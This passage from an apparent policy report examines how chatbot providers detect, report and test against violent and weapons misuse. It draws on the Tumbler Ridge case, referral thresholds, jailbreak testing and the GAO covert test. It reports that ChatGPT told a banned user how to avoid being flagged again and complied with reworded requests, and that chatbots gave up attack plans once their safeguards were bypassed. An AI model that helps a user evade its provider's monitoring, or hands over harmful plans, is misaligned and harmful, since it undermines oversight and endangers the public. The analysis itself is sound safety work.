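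Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Geist (2026) writes that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, was disappointed by what he heard, and that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't change. Two days later, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Solomon that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, to allow for users who might be dangerous even though they hadn't discussed a target, means and timing (O'Leary, 2026). She said that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. She also promised direct contacts for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds that trigger automated flags.

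O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts on its referral criteria "several months" before her letter, so the company had apparently begun to loosen them before the shooting. Nothing in the letter suggests that it then reviewed accounts it had banned under the stricter criteria. It could have done so, since it had preserved the conversations, according to The Next Web. When a provider lowers its threshold, it should reread its recent borderline cases, because some of those users may now qualify for a referral.

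The wording of the test was only part of the problem. The Next Web reports that the employees who wanted to call the police saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is almost exactly what the test required. Their leaders considered the same conversations and disagreed. A looser test would have made a referral more likely, but a provider also needs a way to settle such disagreements. For example, an outside expert in threat assessment could review any case in which a trained reviewer recommends a referral and a manager refuses.

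### Later reporting, lawsuits and the privacy dispute

Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, was the first to publicly describe what was in the shooter's two ChatGPT accounts. Mother Jones published the article on 24 September, and the Canadian site The Tyee republished it in November. Follman told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that Follman's article doesn't disclose its sources. OpenAI hasn't released the chats, so readers can't check his description against them.

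According to Follman, the shooter used her second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban on the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged her and suggested how to avoid another flag. It refused some of her later requests, but complied when she repeated or slightly reworded them. The accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and violent images she had uploaded. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another media report, from November, which alleged that the chatbot had also given advice about weapon accessories.

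If this is right, the second account contained plenty that OpenAI's monitoring could have found. Follman asked the company whether its systems had ever flagged the account, and he says it declined to answer any of his questions. OpenAI has said only that it didn't know about the second account until after the shooting. Its systems may never have flagged the account, which would be a failure of detection. Or they may have flagged it without anyone connecting it with the earlier ban, which would be a failure to recognise a returning user, or a failure of the reviewers if they saw the chats and dismissed them. Anyone designing safeguards would need to know which of these happened.

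Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April and another 30 in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). On 21 September, British Columbia also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants OpenAI to pay for the town's recovery, including rebuilding the school. It is also asking the court to order changes in how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The complaint relies partly on whistleblowers and the Journal's reporting. OpenAI responded that it remains committed to working with governments and the police. According to the complaint, Altman has apologised for the failure to contact them.

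OpenAI has acknowledged that it reviewed the first account, banned it and made no referral. The province alleges that a warning could have prevented the attack, which is probably difficult to prove. Diab notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter well. A report from OpenAI might have added little to what they knew, or it might have made them act.

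The province is also in dispute with OpenAI over access to the chats. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share them with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is independent of the government, asked for OpenAI's policies and its record of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT, but the company didn't comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI has now asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). The investigation is about whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, including whether its replies could influence someone's behaviour. It could reveal much about the chats without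 deciding whether OpenAI should have called the police.

### The poison and bioweapon queries

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on a much larger group of users, whom OpenAI had banned but not reported to the authorities. According to a summary of the Journal's findings, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), in the summer of 2025 hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate enough to be deadly. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies.

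OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons. It said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It also said it refers such queries to the police when it considers them a credible real-world danger.

Accurate answers are evidence that the safeguards failed, but they show little about what the users intended. Some were probably curious or testing the chatbot, as many people who ask prohibited questions are. Pearl also notes that the Journal didn't fully explain how these users came to the company's attention. The report shows that OpenAI had to make hundreds of judgements about intent, but it doesn't establish that the company missed hundreds of would-be poisoners. Outsiders can't check how well it made those judgements.

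A test based on imminent harm suits these cases poorly. Someone who wants to poison a relative might act within days, but someone trying to make a biological weapon could need months. For most of that time the danger wouldn't be imminent, even if it was credible and potentially far worse than a shooting. For weapons, it would make more sense for the provider to consider how much harm the user could do, whether they seem to mean it, and how far they have got, such as whether they already have materials or a target. The provider should then use imminence to decide how fast to act.

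A provider deciding whether to report a user should also consider what the chatbot told them. If the model refused every request, a ban may be enough for a user who shows no other sign of intent. The provider has more reason to make a referral if the model gave an accurate answer, because the user will still have that information after a ban.

### How low the threshold should be

Suppose a user has a probability *p* of actually attacking someone. Let *B* be the harm that a referral would prevent on average if they were going to attack, and *C* the harm it would do if they weren't. A referral does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

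*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 99 times as large as *C*, a provider should refer anyone with more than a 1% chance of attacking. If *B* is 999 times as large, the threshold falls to 0.1%. This is why a threat to kill dozens of people justifies a referral on weaker evidence than a threat to punch someone. *B* also depends on what the police can do with the report. If they already know everything in it, *B* may be close to zero.

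In an invented example, reviewers read 100,000 accounts with violent content, and 20 of the owners would go on to attack someone. Under a strict test, the reviewers might refer 200 people to the police, including 8 of the 20. Under a looser one, they might refer 5,000, including 16. The looser test adds eight attackers, but also 4,792 people who wouldn't have hurt anyone, about 600 for each additional attacker. The 4,800 additional people have on average a 0.17% chance of attacking, so referring them is justified at the 0.1% threshold but not at the 1% threshold. Providers have published nothing that would let anyone replace these figures with real ones.

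Supporters of a lower threshold can point out that a chatbot may be the only place where someone reveals a plan, and that nobody is watching that person after a ban. Diab objects that AI companies lack the context to know whether a threat is real. The police often have context, such as earlier calls to the same house or a record of guns there, so Diab's objection is also a reason to let them judge more cases. But the provider hands over a private conversation each time it asks them to judge one.

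Mistaken referrals can do serious harm. OpenAI said it worried that young people could suffer if police turned up unannounced at their door. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, call this concern "not entirely unreasonable" but argue that a company shouldn't make the trade-off alone. A lower threshold for referrals would also give people a way to harass each other, since anyone who got into another person's account could type a threat and have the police sent to the account owner's home.

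More referrals also require more reading of private conversations, on top of the monitoring described earlier. Geist warns that holding chatbot companies liable over what they report to the police from private conversations would create its own risks, including that people would stop asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they can't face telling a person, and the chatbot can direct them to a helpline. If they expect a visit from the police, they may tell nobody. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

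The case for a lower threshold than OpenAI used in June 2025 seems strong for threats of mass killing, because *B* is so large. It is weaker for vague anger, which is far more common. Providers can also reduce the harm of each mistake by sending uncertain cases to police staff trained in assessing threats, stating their uncertainty, and leaving out anything unrelated to the danger. Direct contacts abroad would increase the benefit, since a warning sent through the FBI and a foreign ministry may arrive too late.

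### What the law requires

US federal law places no general duty on chatbot companies to report a user's violent plans. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets the services it covers disclose messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. Congress wrote the act long before chatbots, and it's debatable how well it applies to them.

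Federal law requires providers that find child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 such reports and Anthropic made 15,079. This duty is easier to apply than a duty to report threats would be, because the material itself is illegal and providers don't have to predict what the user will do.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a law that would require serious online threats to be reported after experts screen the content. It acknowledges that a police visit could startle someone and escalate, and that such a law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where a credible threat of imminent harm wasn't necessarily clear. A law that adopted OpenAI's old test might well have produced the same decision in June 2025, because the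 company's leaders applied that test and concluded that the account didn't meet it.

Some US states regulate chatbots in other ways. Owen and Hayes describe a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires safety protocols and crisis referrals for minors and lets families sue. Referring a teenager to a crisis service is different from reporting a user to the police. Texas has banned AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence.

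The lawsuits could eventually create a duty where legislators haven't. In *Tarasoff*, decided in 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Extending this to chatbots would be a large step, because a therapist has professional training and knows the patient, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and no such relationship with them. OpenAI's position is harder to defend once its staff have read the chats and debated calling the police, as they did in this case.

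Canada's federal privacy law also allows, but does not require, a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. When Owen and Hayes wrote to ministers in February 2026, Canada was the only G7 country without a digital safety regulator or an online harms law. They opposed relying mainly on mandatory reporting, which they thought would be in tension with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and would take effect only once harm was close. They wanted a regulator that could require companies to disclose how they flag conversations and when they call the police. Canada has since proposed the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against the bill's categories of harm.

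Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly inform the authorities if it learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime may have already happened or be likely to happen. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, which requires the danger to be imminent. It is less clear how much of a chatbot counts as hosting. Anthropic publishes reports under the act for "certain features" of Claude's website and app, which implies that it considers other features outside the act's scope.

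### Telling other companies and the public

By warning each other, companies can make it harder for a banned user to start again elsewhere. When Anthropic found the platform giving scientists covert access to AI models, it told the other AI companies affected. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

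Sharing information works best when companies can exchange something precise. Hash-matching needs only a short code for each known abusive image, so companies don't have to send each other the images. Hash-matching accounted for 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports, or about 84%, while classifiers that look for new material accounted for 2,018. A conversation about a weapon has no equivalent code, because the user can reword it. Companies can still share details of a jailbreak, a payment card or the servers a group uses to log in.

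Sharing the names of individual users is harder to justify. If OpenAI wrongly banned a toxicologist and other companies copied the ban, the toxicologist could lose access to every major chatbot, and a successful appeal to OpenAI might not restore access to the others. A company that receives a warning should review the user's account and ban the user only for what it finds there. Providers also need to tell each other when they overturn a ban.

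Public threat reports reach people outside these arrangements. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is typical, with sections on who was responsible, what they did with and without AI, and what effect the campaign had. OpenAI had banned a group of accounts from Russia that were promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. Its investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website containing copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI named the institute, so journalists and other companies could look for the rest of the campaign themselves.

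The companies choose which cases to publish, so these reports can't show how common misuse is, and they leave out whatever the investigators missed. Weapons cases are especially hard to describe safely. A propaganda campaign is already public, but a detailed account of how someone got an answer about a toxin could help the next person who tries.

Publishing totals would carry much less risk. A provider could report how many users it banned over weapons, how many of them had received a dangerous answer, how many it referred to the police, and how often the police found a real threat. With such figures, the public might have learned about the summer 2025 queries without a newspaper investigation. OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report would be an obvious place for them, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't said which figures it will include.

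## Testing whether the safeguards hold

A provider's counts of flags, bans and referrals leave out every user its safeguards missed. To find out what gets through, someone has to attack the service deliberately. Providers do this before a release and invite outsiders to help, and governments and campaign groups also run tests. A chatbot can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so the meaning of a published result depends on the kind of test that produced it.

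### Fixed sets of requests

The easiest test to run is to send the model a fixed list of prohibited requests and count how many it answers. A provider can repeat this on every new version, so it is a good way to catch updates that weaken the safeguards. It also allows fair comparisons between models, since each one gets the same requests.

A fixed list of requests can't adapt to a refusal the way a real user can, though. GPT-5.6 Sol, as described earlier, did well on severe biology requests but badly against prepared attacks. Lists also become less useful over time. Once a list is public, its requests can end up in a model's training text, and a developer that keeps correcting failures on the same list may teach the model little beyond it. Providers should therefore keep some requests private and never train on them.

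A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests on a test list could still fail on 1% of similar requests. If a model fails on a share *p* of such requests, its chance of refusing *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. To support a claimed failure rate of 0.01%, the model would have to refuse every request on a list of about 30,000.

### Expert red teams and bug bounties

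Expert red-teamers change their approach after each refusal, so they can find weaknesses that nobody thought to list. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a test that finds nothing is less conclusive because the testers may have run out of time. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes an expert 40 hours on average, and that each hour is as likely to succeed as any other. A 20-hour test would find nothing about 61% of the time, and a 120-hour test about 5% of the time. A report that experts found no universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without the number of hours they spent.

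Test results also depend on the testers' access. Testers who can see the classifier's scores will find weaknesses faster than ordinary users, and those exempt from bans can keep trying long after an ordinary user would have lost their account. Both arrangements are sensible for finding faults, but they make the results a poor estimate of how well the safeguards would hold on the public service.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each qualifying weakness they report. Its main advantage is variety, since hundreds of people will try things that a provider's own staff wouldn't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also mentions bounties as a way for companies to learn about attacks already spreading online. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. Participants had to apply and accept a non-disclosure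 agreement.

The terms of a bounty affect what people report. If it pays only for universal jailbreaks, people have little reason to submit a method that works on three questions out of ten, which was Willison's objection to Anthropic's contest. An unclaimed reward may mean that the chatbot is strong, or that the money is too little to interest the people who could break it. Publishing the number of active participants and their hours, as Anthropic did, helps readers judge which explanation is more likely. Someone who finds a valuable jailbreak can also keep it or sell it without the provider ever knowing.

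### How to read an attack success rate

Two people can report very different numbers from the same test. For example, testers might try each of 100 prohibited requests 20 times with the classifiers off, then repeat the successful attacks with the classifiers on.

| What the testers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Tries that got an answer | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| Requests answered at least once in 20 tries | 30 of 100 (30%) |
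| Requests with an answer an expert judged accurate and useful | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Requests with a useful answer when the classifiers were on | 3 of 100 (3%) |

Either the 2% or the 30% could be published truthfully, and a company would likely choose the first and a critic the second. The 30% is the attack success rate, because it is counted by request and reported with the number of tries. The 3% best indicates what a user of the complete service could get, provided that the testers adapted their attacks to the classifiers. If they only repeated attacks designed for the unprotected model, the real figure could be much higher.

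Readers also need to know who carried out the attacks and how, because copied prompts, automated search and a week's work by specialists can produce very different success rates on the same model. The choice of topics matters too, since a low average across fraud, hate speech and weapons may hide a high rate for weapons.

Most large tests use an AI model to judge the answers, and its mistakes matter most when jailbreaks rarely succeed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are truly harmful, and the judge catches 9 of them but also wrongly marks 2% of the other 990. It will report about 29 harmful answers, nearly three times the true number. A judge that is too lenient will report too few. Experts should read all the answers marked harmful and a sample of the others, which is manageable when there are only a few dozen to check.

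An answer that breaks the rules can still be useless because it is wrong, too general, or too hard for a beginner to follow. The AI Security Institute cautions that its own results on model compliance don't capture whether the information is accurate or accessible to a novice. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that more capable models lose less of their ability on multiple-choice science tests when jailbroken. It recommends that safety arguments not rely on jailbreaks making answers worse, as some defenders have hoped they generally would.

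### Government testing and the UK figures

Government testers may know things about weapons that a company's staff don't, and they have no product to sell. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that CAISI, the US government's main centre for testing AI models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, US and British government researchers found previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

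Companies sometimes give the government a version of a model with few or no safeguards. Testing it can show how much harm the model could do, but not whether the public version's safeguards would prevent that harm. A statement that the government tested a model could refer to this kind of test or to a test of the safeguards, and agencies publish few details.

The US arrangements are also voluntary. Since June 2026 the White House has been developing a scheme that would let the government test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials told companies the scheme would exclude open-weight models, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*.

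The AI Security Institute publishes a more useful measure of safeguards, the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak when they pose as attackers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the trends report, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. By then the experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

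The first two rows of the table compare two leading models released six months apart. The other two compare different subjects on a single model and come from a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025).

| What the experts attacked | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Earlier model, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later model, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
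| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |

The later model took about 40 times as much work to jailbreak. The tester only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to break the earlier model, but needed a new jailbreak for the later one. The institute attributes the difference to extra layers of protection and faster repair, and expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

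Safeguards have improved, but mostly in biology and at companies that have invested in them. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, and some answered malicious requests without one. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to Davies. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters much more.

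The seven hours needed to find a jailbreak are still only a working day for an expert, and someone who receives a finished jailbreak from a friend may need only minutes to use it. Each figure comes from one team's work on one model, so luck could have changed it considerably. The two models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may have stronger or weaker safeguards.

Expert time is also becoming a less complete measure of how hard safeguards are to break. The institute's automated search replaced much of the human effort with hundreds of thousands of queries. Along with expert hours, testers should report how many queries they used, how many flags those queries set off and how many accounts they would have lost.

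### The GAO covert test

In a covert test, the provider doesn't know it is being tested, so the investigators face the same account monitoring as everyone else. GAO ran the most prominent one in spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. It chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because usage statistics showed they were the four most-used platforms as of that April. After talking to experts, it picked two scenarios: a home-made bomb intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and replaced their names with letters in the results.

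The safeguards on all four platforms GAO tested responded by refusing requests, removing material or suspending the account. GAO got past them with common techniques, and each platform produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. The investigators asked experts which parts of the plans they could check safely, then verified those parts through research, surveillance and interviews. They consulted a bomb squad commander from a large city's fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

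Testers need to record what the user had already received when each safeguard reacted. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), drawing on reporting by MS NOW, relates that one platform locked GAO's account only after handing over the information, and another deleted parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake. Testers who checked only whether safeguards reacted would have given all four platforms full marks. Locking an account may still help investigators, even when it comes too late to keep a complete plan from the user.

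Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and use several layers to catch wrongdoing, and that they had made improvements since the test. They accepted that users can extract dangerous information but disputed parts of the report. SpaceXAI pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account, which it considers lower risk and moderates differently. A payment record does make a user easier to trace. The different moderation helps explain the result, but it is a weak excuse because an attacker can buy a subscription too.

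The companies also complained that GAO had no control group to show whether its investigators could have found the same material with a search engine. GAO agrees that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That comparison is a judgement because GAO had no control group. In a better test, a second team would work on the same scenarios for the same time with only a search engine, and experts would grade both sets of plans without knowing which was which.

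That gap weakens any claim about how much danger the chatbots added, but it matters little to whether the safeguards held, because the platforms supplied the plans even though they treated the requests as ones to block.

GAO tested each platform only once, so the results can't show how often an attempt would work on a given platform or how the platforms rank, especially since their tasks differed. But all four attempts succeeded, which would happen less than 5% of the time if every attempt had the same chance of success and that chance were below about 47%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the success of investigators with this level of skill. Other people might take much longer, and GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

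Neither scenario involved biological weapons, where the AI Security Institute found the strongest defences. GAO's result fits the institute's finding that jailbreaking the same model can take hours on biology and minutes on another subject.

An earlier covert test, published in March 2026, covered more chatbots. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. Eight of the ten chatbots they tried helped plan violence in more than half of their responses, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). The test counted individual responses, including suggestions about targets and weapons, so its rates aren't comparable with GAO's four completed plans. The results suggest that most of the chatbots weren't cautious enough even when users posed as children.

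### Repairing what a test finds

A provider that receives a report of a jailbreak first has to reproduce it. To do so, it needs the model version, the type of account and the whole conversation. It also has to try more than a few times, because the same prompt can get different answers. If a method works one time in ten, five attempts will all fail about 59% of the time, and a reviewer who stops there could dismiss a genuine report.

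The provider next needs to find out which layers failed. It can often change a classifier's rules or threshold quickly, while retraining the chatbot takes longer. The quickest patch is to block the reported wording, but an attacker may get round it by changing a few words. Anthropic has said that one universal jailbreak from government testers led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one method. The provider should test any repair on variations of the jailbreak that the people who made the repair haven't seen.

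The test should also repeat the original attack enough times that chance is an unlikely explanation for its failure. If the attack used to work one time in ten, it must fail 29 times in a row before the probability of seeing that with a useless repair drops below 5%. Ideally, the person who found the jailbreak also attacks the new version, because they know what they would have tried next.

Patches can block harmless users, and ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. Suppose a patch raises the wrongful refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.06%. In a sample of 5,000 messages, that would add half a refusal on average, which nobody would notice. Over 100 million messages it would add 10,000, and specialists such as microbiologists could receive most of them. The provider therefore needs to test the patch on real questions from the affected field before releasing it to everyone.

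Other people may already have used the jailbreak, so the provider should search the messages it still holds for similar attempts and review any accounts that received dangerous answers. Jailbreaks are harder to fix in models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can fix the next version but can't patch the copies people already have.

Once the repair works, the provider should tell whoever reported the problem and warn other companies, since a jailbreak for one model sometimes works on another. The public can learn what kind of weakness it was, how serious, and when the provider fixed it, without seeing the prompt. GAO likewise withheld its methods and the names attached to each plan, and shared its findings with the companies that asked. It released its report about six months after the tests, which gave the companies time to act, but only another test could show whether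 their improvements work.

### Protection for outside testers

Independent testers have reasons to publish results that a provider would prefer to keep quiet, but they can lose their accounts for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit unauthorised testing, and better monitoring increases the risk to researchers because it catches them along with attackers. A tester who convincingly poses as a would-be bomber could also be referred to the police.

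GAO could presumably manage without the account it lost, but a doctoral student might lose access to the service their thesis is about. Such researchers have a reason to test cautiously, or to study open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider can ban them. The public may then learn least about the most widely used chatbots.

Researchers' legal position is also uncertain. In the United States, they worry mainly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under it for good-faith security research. The department was thinking of flaws in computer security, and it isn't clear that talking a chatbot into giving weapons advice counts as such research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

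A company's permission to test its chatbot doesn't remove every legal risk. In the UK, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist unless the person collecting it has a reasonable excuse. Academic research and journalism can qualify, but a tester would be wise to have a written plan and secure storage before collecting any dangerous answers.

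In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on AI companies to give good-faith researchers a "safe harbour". Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed disclosure rules, and would protect them from losing their accounts. The second promise matters because researchers who lose their accounts may be unable to finish their work, even if they can't be sued.

Any banned attacker could claim to be a researcher. Registering tests in advance would mostly solve this problem. The tester would give their name, accounts, subjects and dates, and agree to report dangerous answers privately. The provider would keep monitoring the accounts but have a person check the registration before banning anyone.

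However, a provider that knows which accounts belong to testers could apply stricter safeguards to those accounts, or approve only friendly researchers. A university or another outside body could hold the register of testers instead, and confirm a tester's status only when the provider is about to ban or report them. The test would stay covert until then, and the provider could still tell the tester from an attacker.
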